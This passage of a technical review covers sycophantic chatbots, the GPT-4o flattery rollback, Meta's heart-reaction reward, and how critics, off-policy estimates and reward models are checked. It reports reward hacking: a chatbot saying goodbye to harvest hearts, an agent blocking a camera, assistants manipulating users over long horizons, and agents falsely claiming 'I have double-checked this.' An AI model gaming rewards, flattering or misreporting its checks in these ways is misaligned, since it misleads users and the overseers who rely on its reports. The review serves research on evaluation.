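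Flattering advice can affect people's relationships. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. On seven-point scales, people who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher.

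These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism. The researchers also measured intentions right after a single conversation, so the "dependence" in the title is a stated wish to come back, not an observed habit.

In the main trial of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the flattering chatbot felt better after their conversations than people with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with other people.

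That effect is small, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory in advance, so another trial needs to confirm it. Still, it is direct evidence that a chatbot can improve people's mood while worsening a measure that changes more slowly.

Other trials show how hard it is to isolate the effect of using a chatbot at all. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. As *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* explains, heavier use was associated with more dependence and less socialising, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it may be that lonely people simply used it more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day trial with 992 people, found that feelings of closeness to a chatbot depended more on repeated use than on whether it adapted to the user.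 A company that only compares two versions of its assistant would miss any effect they share.

The most encouraging result comes from Flourish, an app designed to improve well-being. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 US students to either the app or a waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings (d = 0.33). They also did slightly better on loneliness, belonging and flourishing, but not on depression, anxiety or stress. The students knew whether they had the app, so expecting to benefit could explain some of the gain. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it.

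### When companies trained on users' reactions

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that its changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company's usual evaluations and small user tests did not detect the problem. Some experts had concerns about the chatbot's style, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update because the other results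 were good.

In its first statement, quoted by Willison in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its account does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone, because OpenAI made several changes at once and ChatGPT's memory feature strengthened the effect.

In a more controlled test at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give a reply a heart, or "Love" reaction, which only about 0.1% of replies get. They chose hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. Hearts therefore served as a surrogate for retention, but a correlation in ordinary usage records doesn't establish that whatever earns a heart also makes people stay.

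The researchers trained three versions of a Llama model with different weights on this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

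The reward model predicted hearts accurately across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average scores and the change in heart reactions. Yet the version with the highest weight began to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in consecutive replies.

Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. If a heart is thanks for the whole conversation, the goodbye gets credit that belongs to the earlier replies. Both retrained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

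### The case for a longer horizon

These two cases are good evidence against relying on immediate reactions. Whether later reactions would be better depends on what the company counts. Recommender systems choose what people see on social media and video sites. Denton and colleagues describe how developers of these systems moved from clicks and likes to "long-term value", which in practice they mostly defined as continued use. Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot might do well by that standard, since people wanted to return to it.

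Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for training that focuses on immediate preferences and neglects later effects. They argue that help that is useful once can do harm when repeated. An assistant that does part of someone's job saves effort each time, but the person may lose the skill. They cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI became more productive at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. Someone rating single answers can't see this kind of change.

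The paper proposes balancing short-term and long-term goals, including effects on other people, instead of replacing preferences with one fixed idea of welfare. It reviews other research and does not test a training method, so it makes a better case for measuring long-term effects than for training on them.

Anderson and colleagues propose something more specific. Companies should offer at least one widely available mode that users can switch on, and should train and test it for long-term well-being. Immediate preferences would remain a reasonable target for tasks such as coding and summarising. They describe three possible training signals, from cheapest to most expensive:

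- **Scores for single replies.** These could reward replies that, for example, invite the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would still have to show that such replies lead to better outcomes.
- **A value model for conversations.** This would predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation. Developers could use its predictions for potential-based shaping, but would still have to decide which outcome it should predict.
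- **Comparisons of whole trajectories.** Once the results are known, training would favour the conversations that led to less regret or greater clarity.

Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone whose romantic interest is unclear. Telling the user that the other person is probably busy may be reasonable once. Repeating that answer for several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Only the third signal would directly compare how things turned out.

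Anderson and colleagues argue that comparing whole trajectories removes the need to divide credit among replies. But if every reply in a trajectory gets the same credit, the signal becomes noisier as the trajectory gets longer, as it does in GRPO.

### Sparse data and privacy

Suppose two versions of an assistant differ in their effect on well-being by d = 0.2, about the size of the effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial. With 200 people per version, the difference would reach twice its standard error. A smaller change to the assistant might have an effect of only 0.02, and reaching the same threshold would take 20,000 people per version. If 5% of users answer a follow-up survey, the company would have to ask 400,000 people for each version.

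A service with hundreds of millions of users could do that, although those who answer may differ from those who don't. Training is harder than comparing versions because it requires working out which replies affected users' welfare. The company may also have replaced the model before a one-year result arrives. A surrogate index could forecast that result earlier, but a new model might change how early signs relate to later welfare.

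Denton and colleagues add that many other things affect people's lives, so it is difficult to trace an outcome to a model's behaviour. Randomly assigning users to different versions of the model solves this problem when comparing whole versions. Without random assignment, the company would need details of users' health, finances and relationships to correct for differences between them, so better causal estimates could mean less privacy.

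Anderson and colleagues respond to the privacy objection by calling for voluntary follow-ups that collect as little information as possible. They also argue that avoiding such measurement isn't neutral, because companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how.

### Whose idea of a good life?

Any measure of welfare assumes a view of what is good for people. In the nursing example, an assistant trained to increase meaning in users' lives would encourage the accountant to retrain as a nurse, while one trained to protect their relationships would encourage her to stay. Critics worry that an assistant trained for users' welfare would be paternalistic and impose its developers' values.

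Anderson and colleagues propose letting users choose a role for the assistant. A *concierge* does what they ask, a *collaborator* thinks a problem through with them, and a *coach* challenges them when it matters. The assistant would explain any disagreement by citing the evidence or the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change its role. The accountant could ask for a coach to help her retrain, without having to accept a company's general theory of the good life. Anderson and colleagues accept that default settings and labels would still influence people.

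An optional mode also does nothing for people who leave it off. In another study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose the flattering one were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave objective advice. The result is only weak evidence about how many people would switch on a clearly described coaching mode, since they might choose differently when planning ahead. But it suggests that companies should limit flattery in the default mode too.

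Another objection is that better product design could achieve this without new training. The Flourish app gives that view some support. It combines several language models with exercises, weekly summaries and encouragement to spend time with other people. Anderson and colleagues reply that instructions and design features will keep conflicting with a model trained for approval. A trial comparing a redesigned app with a retrained model would help show which view is right.

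### Changing the person who gives the score

Training an assistant over a long horizon can also reward it for influencing the person whose outcomes determine its score. If people judge their lives against their expectations, the assistant can raise their satisfaction by helping them solve a problem or by persuading them to expect less. The accountant would eventually report the same low regret whichever choice she made, so a reward based on regret would favour the choice the assistant could more easily talk her into.

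Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research that raised a similar concern about recommender systems, which may shape people's preferences over time instead of adapting to them. Immediate feedback can also encourage manipulation, as it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments. But training that credits each reply only with the user's immediate reaction doesn't reward an assistant for influencing the user now to get better ratings later. If training counted ratings over a year, an assistant could earn higher ratings later by spending months making someone trusting or dependent, much as the agent in the box task gained reward by blocking the camera.

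Opt-in modes and user-chosen roles do not remove this incentive. A user who agrees to coaching has not agreed to every way of raising the score. Anderson and colleagues suggest treating truthfulness and the user's agency as separate training goals, with explicit limits on manipulation. That would help only if developers could recognise gradual manipulation.

Developers could also score outcomes that depend less on the user's opinion, such as whether the accountant finished her course. The assistant might then steer her towards an easier course. MONA would avoid rewarding such long-term plans, but the assistant would depend on an overseer's forecast of what is good for her.

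### Testing before training

Two systems have come close to training on delayed outcomes, but neither used people's actual later welfare. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbots learned from simulated results. Meta's chatbot learned from heart reactions, which predicted second-week use. Han and colleagues name retention itself as a possible future target but warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. According to Denton and colleagues, evidence about long-term effects usually arrives after a model has been developed and rarely influences its training.

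Anderson and colleagues suggest using voluntary follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them. That order makes sense because training on follow-ups can reward an assistant for influencing users. Occasionally using them to choose between finished versions optimizes for the scores far less than thousands of training updates do. Some risk remains, because the highest-scoring version may have changed people's survey answers more than their lives.

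## How can a learned value function be checked?

When outcomes take a year to observe, developers have to rely on a critic's forecasts in the meantime, but a critic can fit its training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. The most direct check is to run the policy many times from the same state and compare the average return with the critic's estimate. If developers can't run the policy, they have only records from an older policy, which become much less informative as the horizon grows.

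### Why a low training error is not enough

A bootstrapped critic can't compare its estimates with the true values, because nobody knows them. It reduces the Bellman error instead. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out how the two kinds of error are related. Let Δ be the value error, the estimate minus the true value. The true values have no Bellman error, so subtracting them from the estimates leaves

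Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The Bellman error therefore shows how much the value error changes from one step to the next, and says little about its size. If every estimate is too high by 1 and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the Bellman error averages 1 in absolute terms. It is a hundred times larger, although the estimates are exactly as far from the truth.

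With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a Bellman error of +1 everywhere means a value error of 1/(1 − γ) = 100, because errors accumulate over the steps. If the value errors alternate in sign from one step to the next, a value error of only about 0.5 produces a Bellman error of the same size, since 0.503 + 0.99 × 0.503 ≈ 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that a Bellman error averaging 1 in absolute size is compatible with a value error averaging anything from about 0.5 to 100.

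That range assumes the developer can measure the Bellman error everywhere the policy goes. If the data have gaps, the error in the value estimates has no upper limit. Suppose a task has two states and every reward is 0, so all the true values are 0. The data contain the step from the first state to the second, but nothing after it. A critic that values the first state at 99 and the second at 100 has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0 on all the data, and the Bellman error stays 0 if both estimates are multiplied by a thousand.

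Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems in practice when they used two methods to estimate the values of expert policies for five simulated robots. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) reduces the Bellman error directly. In each round, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) fits its estimates to the reward plus the discounted estimates from an earlier round, which it holds fixed. The table shows the results for a humanoid robot, with the value error as a share of the average true value.

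| Recorded data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own actions | BRM | 1.11 | 6% |
| Expert's own actions | FQE | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noisy actions, half of them random | BRM | 0.07 | 63% |
| Noisy actions, half of them random | FQE | 483.69 | 10% |

A developer who picked the critic with the lowest Bellman error would have picked the worst one. Bellman residual minimization (BRM) can lower its Bellman error by changing the estimate for the next state until it agrees with the current one, even if both are wrong. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) can't do this, because it holds the next state's estimate fixed during each round. FQE had lower value error than BRM on every noisy dataset, for all five robots.

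The Bellman error can still help a developer follow the progress of a single training run. Fujimoto and colleagues found that among critics trained by the same method on the policy's own data, those with a lower Bellman error usually had a lower value error too.

Critics for language models often train on final outcomes instead of on other estimates, so the Bellman error doesn't come into it. Their training error is hard to interpret for a different reason. If the true chance of success is 50%, even a perfect critic has a squared error of 0.25 on each attempt, because every attempt ends in 1 or 0. Developers therefore tend to report the **explained variance**, which Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, define as

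explained variance = 1 − Var(R − V) / Var(R)

Here R is the outcome and V the estimate. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the critic predicts no better than a constant would. The measure ignores any error shared by all the estimates, so adding 0.3 to every estimate would leave the score unchanged.

### Comparing estimates with rollouts

If the true chance of success from a state is p, the fraction of n rollouts that succeed has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is 0.11 with 20 rollouts and 0.03 with 256.

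*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) tested the critics that PPO trains against 256 rollouts per state. Its largest model, DeepSeekMath 7B, solved competition math problems, and the paper compared the critic's estimate with the rollouts after each step of the model's reasoning. The critics scored well on the usual measure, with an explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, but the critic often gave high values to states from which the model nearly always failed and low values to promising ones. At best, about 65% of its estimates were within 0.05 of the rollout average.

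The researchers also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest value to the best one. For most of training, the critic did little better than guessing, which would succeed 20% of the time. Its errors were larger towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had partly memorised how solutions begin, while later steps vary too much for memorisation to help.

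The critic's failure to rank steps may be partly due to noise in the test. Most steps barely change the chance of success, and 256 rollouts can't reliably separate two steps whose true values differ by 0.02. However, averages of just nine fresh rollouts identified the best step much more often than the critic did, so noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. VinePPO uses such averages in place of a critic. Each update takes longer, but training reached PPO's best accuracy in a third to two thirds of the time PPO took.

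A critic can explain most of the variance in outcomes and still be useless for ranking steps within a problem if it has learned only which problems are hard. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that gives 0.95 to every step of an easy problem and 0.05 to every step of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.81. But because its values don't vary within a problem, it assigns credit no more finely than GRPO does.

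A trained critic can do little more than predict the average score for each problem. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected about 5,000 unfinished solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems and ran 20 rollouts from each to estimate its value. On problems it had not trained on, a PPO critic had an average error of 0.161. Using the average score of 40 attempts at the problem as the estimate gave an error of 0.164, and the critic's estimates were nearly identical to those averages. Noise in the rollouts inflates both errors, by up to about 0.09 where success and failure are equally likely, but it can't explain why the critic barely improved on the average.

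Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, separated the two abilities with a measure called AUC, the probability that the critic scores a successful attempt above a failed one. A score of 0.5 is chance. They stopped attempts at different lengths and compared the critic's scores with how each attempt eventually ended:

| Tokens the critic has read | AUC, all attempts together | AUC, attempts at the same problem |
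|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 1,024 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 2,048 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

After 256 tokens the critic scores very well in the first column, but 99.6% of the variation in its scores is between problems. The low figure in the second column may not be a fault in the critic, because attempts at the same problem may really have the same chance of success when they have barely begun. A perfect critic would then score 0.5 too. Rollouts from the stopping points could settle this, but comparing each attempt with its own final result can't. The second column is also less certain, because only 46 of the 128 problems had both successful and failed attempts.

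Li and colleagues' critic got better at ranking attempts as they went on, whereas Kazemnejad and colleagues found larger errors at later steps. Li and colleagues' test was easier, because two attempts that diverged thousands of tokens ago are easier to tell apart than five alternatives for the next step, and 62% of the attempts had finished by 4,096 tokens. They had also trained their critic on about 563,000 attempts with known results. A critic that passes their test may be good enough to score whole attempts, but it needs to pass Kazemnejad and colleagues' harder test to assign credit to single steps.

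### A critic that reasons before it scores

An ordinary critic reads the text and puts out a number immediately. Shan and colleagues, who had found that making such critics larger barely helped, built a **generative critic**, a language model that writes a short analysis and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its instructions state the size of the model it is assessing and how often that model has been succeeding. The critic first learned to imitate analyses written by GPT-5, then trained by reinforcement learning with the reward

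1 − (outcome − estimate)²

On average, this reward is highest when the estimate equals the true probability of success, so the critic gains nothing by exaggerating.

To test ranking, the researchers took 1,024 mathematics problems, each with up to eight candidate continuations, and used 32 rollouts to estimate how good each candidate was. The table shows how often each critic ranked the best candidate first.

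| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Both critics beat chance, and the generative one was clearly better, but with eight candidates it still failed to pick the best one in two out of three cases. Some of those misses may have been near ties. Measuring how much less successful the chosen candidate was than the best one would have shown whether they were.

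The researchers then tested both critics on problems increasingly unlike the training data:

| Test problems | Difference from training | Mean squared error, ordinary | Mean squared error, generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH 500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

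The generative critic's lead was larger on all the unfamiliar sets. But errors did not rise steadily as problems became less like the training data, and both critics were more accurate on AIME, a hard math competition, than on familiar problems. This is probably because the model rarely solves AIME problems, so most true values are near zero and easy to predict. A low error on a new kind of task is therefore reassuring only if it is lower than the error from a simple guess, such as always predicting the model's average success rate on that task.

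GPT-5 did poorly when the researchers only prompted it for estimates. Its mean squared error was 0.129, or a typical error of 0.36 in the probability of success. The much smaller trained critic had a mean squared error of 0.051, or a typical error of 0.23. GPT-5's mean squared error rose to 0.164 when it didn't have the facts about the model it was assessing. It may have judged the mathematics well, but a value also depends on what a particular 8-billion-parameter model will do next. More capable models released since then would also lack this information unless someone supplied it.

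The better estimates take more computing. Shan and colleagues calculate that each update takes 2.1 times as much computing with their critic as with PPO, and 4.3 times as much with VinePPO's rollouts.

### Beyond mathematics

Almost all these tests used mathematics problems with answers a program can check, and Shan and colleagues tested their generative critic only with Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Venkatraman and colleagues also used Qwen models, but on a wider range of tasks, including Sudoku puzzles that the model filled in one cell per turn. On Sudoku, training with an ordinary critic did worse than training with the group's average score. When the critic could see the solved puzzle, which the model could not, its explained variance rose and training with it did better than both other methods.

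Their paper also contains a cheap way to check whether a critic adds anything to the group average. It mixes the two:

baseline = (1 − ρ) × average score of the other attempts + ρ × critic's estimate

After each batch of attempts, the training program finds the ρ that would have predicted the results best. If ρ stays near 0, the critic is adding almost nothing. ρ rose higher in Sudoku than in any other task, even though relying on the critic alone had worked worst there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic was poor early in training and that the policy never recovered, which a check at the end of training would not have shown.

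Even when developers can restore an agent's exact state, rollouts can be slow. *ProAct* (2026), which trains language models to play games by looking ahead, reports that a model with 4 billion parameters needs 3 to 6 seconds per step. At that speed, 256 rollouts of 50 steps from a single state would take 11 to 21 hours of computing, although many could run at the same time. *ProAct* instead uses random actions for its rollouts. These are much faster, but they measure how well a random player would do from that state, so a position that a competent agent could easily win may look hopeless.

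### Checking a new policy against old records

Some policies can't be run until someone has decided whether to trust them. A hospital can't try a doubtful treatment policy on patients hundreds of times, and nobody can replay a year of a user's life. **Off-policy evaluation** uses records of an older policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

Suppose an old agent reproduces the bug in half of its attempts and guesses in the other half, succeeding 70% and 30% of the time. A new agent would reproduce it 90% of the time and otherwise work in the same way, so its true success rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. **Importance sampling** recovers this figure from the old agent's records by giving each run a weight, w, which is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Runs that reproduced the bug get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.1/0.5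 = 0.2:

0.5 × 1.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66

The method is correct on average and doesn't require a model of the task. It does require the old policy's action probabilities and **coverage**, meaning that the old policy had some chance of taking any action the new one might take.

When a run has several steps, its weight is the product of the weights at each step. This causes what *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls the curse of horizon. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two actions at every step and the new one chooses the first action 66% of the time. The weights are 1.32 and 0.68, which average 1, and their squares average about 1.1. After 100 independent steps, the squared weight averages 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old runs by this figure gives the number of runs of the new policy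 they are worth, so a million old runs would be worth only about 70.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example where the true variance of the weights is 256 after 16 steps, 73,000 after 32 and 5.8 billion after 64. A typical run in this example has a weight of about 0.005, while a few rare runs have enormous weights. If the records include none of the rare runs, the estimate can be badly wrong without looking uncertain. When the variance is estimated from 100,000 simulated runs, the figure for 64 steps is lower than the one for 32. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), the values often became too large for the computer to represent.

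### Using a model of the values

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the product of weights because it learns from single recorded steps:

Qₖ₊₁(s, a) = best fit to r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Qₖ(s′, a′)

Here π is the new policy, the sum runs over its possible next actions, and k counts the rounds. Jiang and Xie illustrate the benefit with a task that has one state and two actions. If the old policy chose at random and the new one always takes the first action, importance sampling can use only runs that took the first action every time, which is about one run in a million over 20 steps. Fitted Q-evaluation can use every step at which the old policy took the first action.

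FQE's drawback is that its estimates are biased. In the robot experiments, its value error was at most 11% with the expert's own data and 10% to 30% with the noisiest data. The researchers could measure those errors only because they could also run the expert. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such bias is generally hard to measure from the records alone. FQE also produces another learned value function, so even if it agrees with the critic, both may be making the same mistake.

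Jiang and Li combine the two approaches in a **doubly robust** estimate. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it:

estimate = V̂(s) + w(r − Q̂(s, a))

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the model's predictions for the new policy. In the bug example, suppose the model wrongly predicts that reproducing the bug leads to success 80% of the time, but is right about guessing. On its own it would put the new agent's success rate at 0.75. The records show that it overrates reproducing the bug by 0.1, which gives

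0.75 + 0.5 × 1.8 × (0.7 − 0.8) = 0.66

The variance of the estimate from one run is 0.35, compared with 0.70 for importance sampling, so half as many records give the same precision. For longer runs, the method makes the same correction at every step, working back from the end:

estimateₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ(rₜ + γ estimateₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

The estimate stays correct on average even if the model is poor, as long as the weights are right and the model was fitted on separate data. The curse of horizon remains, because the weights still multiply any later randomness in the rewards or the environment. Jiang and Li show that the variance can be large even with perfect value estimates. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) later proposed a weighted version of the estimator and a second one that blends this version with purely model-based predictions.

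### What the records have to cover

Another way to avoid the product is to compare how often each policy reaches a given state and action. In the key task, suppose the old agent picked up the key half the time and the new one would pick it up 90% of the time. The weight at the door is then 1.8 with the key and 0.2 without it, however many apples come in between. Ordinary importance sampling would also multiply by the weights of 98 choices that made no difference. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that the error of such a method grows only polynomially with the horizon.

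*Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies these weights to AI agents. It notes that the weights also become large, and the estimate imprecise, if the new policy often goes where the old one rarely went. The method also fails if the recorded state does not show whether the agent has the key. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) explains that when the records omit part of the state, the variance of general-purpose methods, including doubly robust ones, usually grows exponentially with the horizon.

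Language-model agents have a version of this problem even with complete records. Their state includes everything they have written so far, so two long runs almost never reach the same state. The chance of reaching a state is the chance of the whole sequence that led to it, so the weight is again the full product. Developers could summarise the state to make runs comparable, but the summary might omit something that matters later.

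*Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) distinguishes three conditions that records must meet when part of the state is hidden. The old policy must have given each action a reasonable probability, the recorded histories must cover the range of hidden states, and later events must help distinguish those states. An assistant's logs could easily fail the second condition, for example if people in serious financial trouble rarely used it.

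Researchers have not agreed on a single number for how much coverage is enough. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) says the right definition of coverage had remained unclear even for simple linear models, and proposes a new one. Developers can improve coverage in advance by making the old policy choose at random a small part of the time and recording the probability of each choice. Jiang and Xie note that this is common in systems that make one decision at a time. Choosing at random is reasonable for ordering search results but not for deleting a customer's files.

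### Which tests to run first

Calibration is the easiest check to start with, because it needs only one final result per state. If a critic is calibrated, about 70% of the states it values at about 0.7 lead to success. Li and colleagues show that good ranking doesn't guarantee calibration. Between two checkpoints of the same critic, the AUC, which measures ranking, rose from 0.923 to 0.930, while the share of scores below 0 or above 1 rose from 4% to 56%. Those scores could still rank attempts, but they weren't valid probabilities.

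Checking calibration separately for short and long responses also helps. Li and colleagues' critic gave longer responses lower scores even when the problem and result were the same. When they used its raw score as a reward, the model's responses became 73% shorter within 100 updates. They fixed this by correcting the scores for length and converting them to pass or fail.

A critic that has learned only how difficult each problem is can still be perfectly calibrated, so it should also be tested on ranking alternatives from the same state. This test requires rollouts from each alternative, and detecting smaller differences takes more of them. With 200 rollouts from each of two alternatives, the difference between success rates of 50% and 60% is about twice its standard error. The critic's ranking accuracy should be compared with chance, the group average and other critics.

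Both tests then need repeating on unfamiliar tasks and on later versions of the policy. Over 300 updates, Li and colleagues' critic ranked attempts as well as before, but the share it passed rose to about 5 percentage points above the true success rate. The critic became unreliable under a more drastic change, which limited responses to 1,024 tokens. Fewer than 1% of responses finished, and only 21% of the responses it passed were correct. The score of a model trained under that limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1% on separate test problems.

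Finally, the developer should break the errors down by how far into the run each state comes, because the average error can be low even when estimates at later steps are poor. The developer should also take a separate sample of states that follow a mistake, since a run that goes wrong can reach situations that successful runs never do. Rollouts from late states are shorter, so an agent's developer can run more of them, while estimates from early states need full-length rollouts. If the outcome takes a year, the developer has to save some early estimates and wait to compare them with what happened, as a company does when it checks a surrogate index.

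## How can a reward model be checked on long tasks?

Rollouts can't check a reward model the way they check a value estimate, because the same reward model would score every run. A reward model is supposed to reflect what people want, so every check depends on a later outcome or on a judgment that the developer trusts more than the model's. The easiest checks compare the model's scores with human choices between short pieces of behaviour, and they can miss the errors that training will amplify.

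### What an accuracy figure can hide

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs that the reward model ranks in the right order. Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs of short clips of a coding agent at work. In about 5% of clips, the agent writes "I have double-checked this", whether or not it has. In 900 pairs, both clips contain the phrase or neither does, and the reward model always picks the better clip. In the other 100, only one clip contains the phrase, and the model always picks that clip, which is the better one half of the time. The model is therefore right on 950 pairs, an accuracy of 95%.

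Suppose two reward models each make 50 errors on the same test, so they have the same accuracy. One model's errors are random and largely cancel out over a long run. The other's all favour clips that contain a particular phrase, so they add up. If clips differ in quality by at most 1 point and the phrase adds 2, then over a run of 60 clips, doing the best possible work instead of the worst earns at most 60 extra points, while writing the phrase in every clip earns an extra 120. Training will therefore lead the agent to write the phrase in almost every clip, even if that leaves less time to fix the bug it was assigned.

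Measuring accuracy again during training would reveal the problem only for a while. When half of the clips contain the phrase, half of the pairs are mixed and accuracy falls to 75%. Once every clip contains it, no pairs are mixed and accuracy rises to 100%. The developer could find the error in the original data by measuring accuracy on only the 100 mixed pairs, where it is 50%, but would first have to suspect the phrase.

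*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns more generally that a reward model's accuracy on outputs very different from the current policy's can be misleading, because training applies the reward model only to the current policy's outputs.

### Benchmarks for answers and for whole runs

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model scored 84.1% on average, but 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u.

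Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested judgments of whole agent runs. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs of runs in which agents with access to software tools attempt the same task. Guessing would score 50%, and the best judge, the language model Qwen-Plus, scored 70%. Four reward models appear in the results of both benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Plan-RewardBench |
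|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 84.1% | 65.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 78.4% | 66.5% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 52.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5% | 69.2% |

The model with the lowest score on single answers did best on whole runs, and another scored close to chance. Accuracy also fell sharply on long inputs, and several judges did worse than chance above 32,000 tokens, a length that software agents often exceed.

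Judges sometimes erred by favouring a visible habit, as in the example. When a task didn't call for tools, they often preferred a run with needless tool calls to a direct answer, which Wang and colleagues call "effort bias". They also tended to reward an agent for retrying after an error, even if it repeated the same failed call. Language models supplied the benchmark's labels. Two people who judged 291 of the pairs largely agreed with each other, which suggests that most pairs have a clear answer, but their agreement doesn't show that the labels always match it.

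### Do benchmark scores predict the results of training?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of policies trained on it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a correlation of 0.77 for a benchmark designed to predict training results.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it chooses among answers better than it predicts the results of training a policy on it. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model, the quality of the chosen answers had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark scores. The researchers also trained policies on 17 reward models with PPO. Very low scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored anywhere from about 50% to 68% produced similar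 results. Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they were built on a different base model from the policy.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that explain their reasoning before they choose. The models had almost the same accuracy, but one more often made the right choice for the wrong reason:

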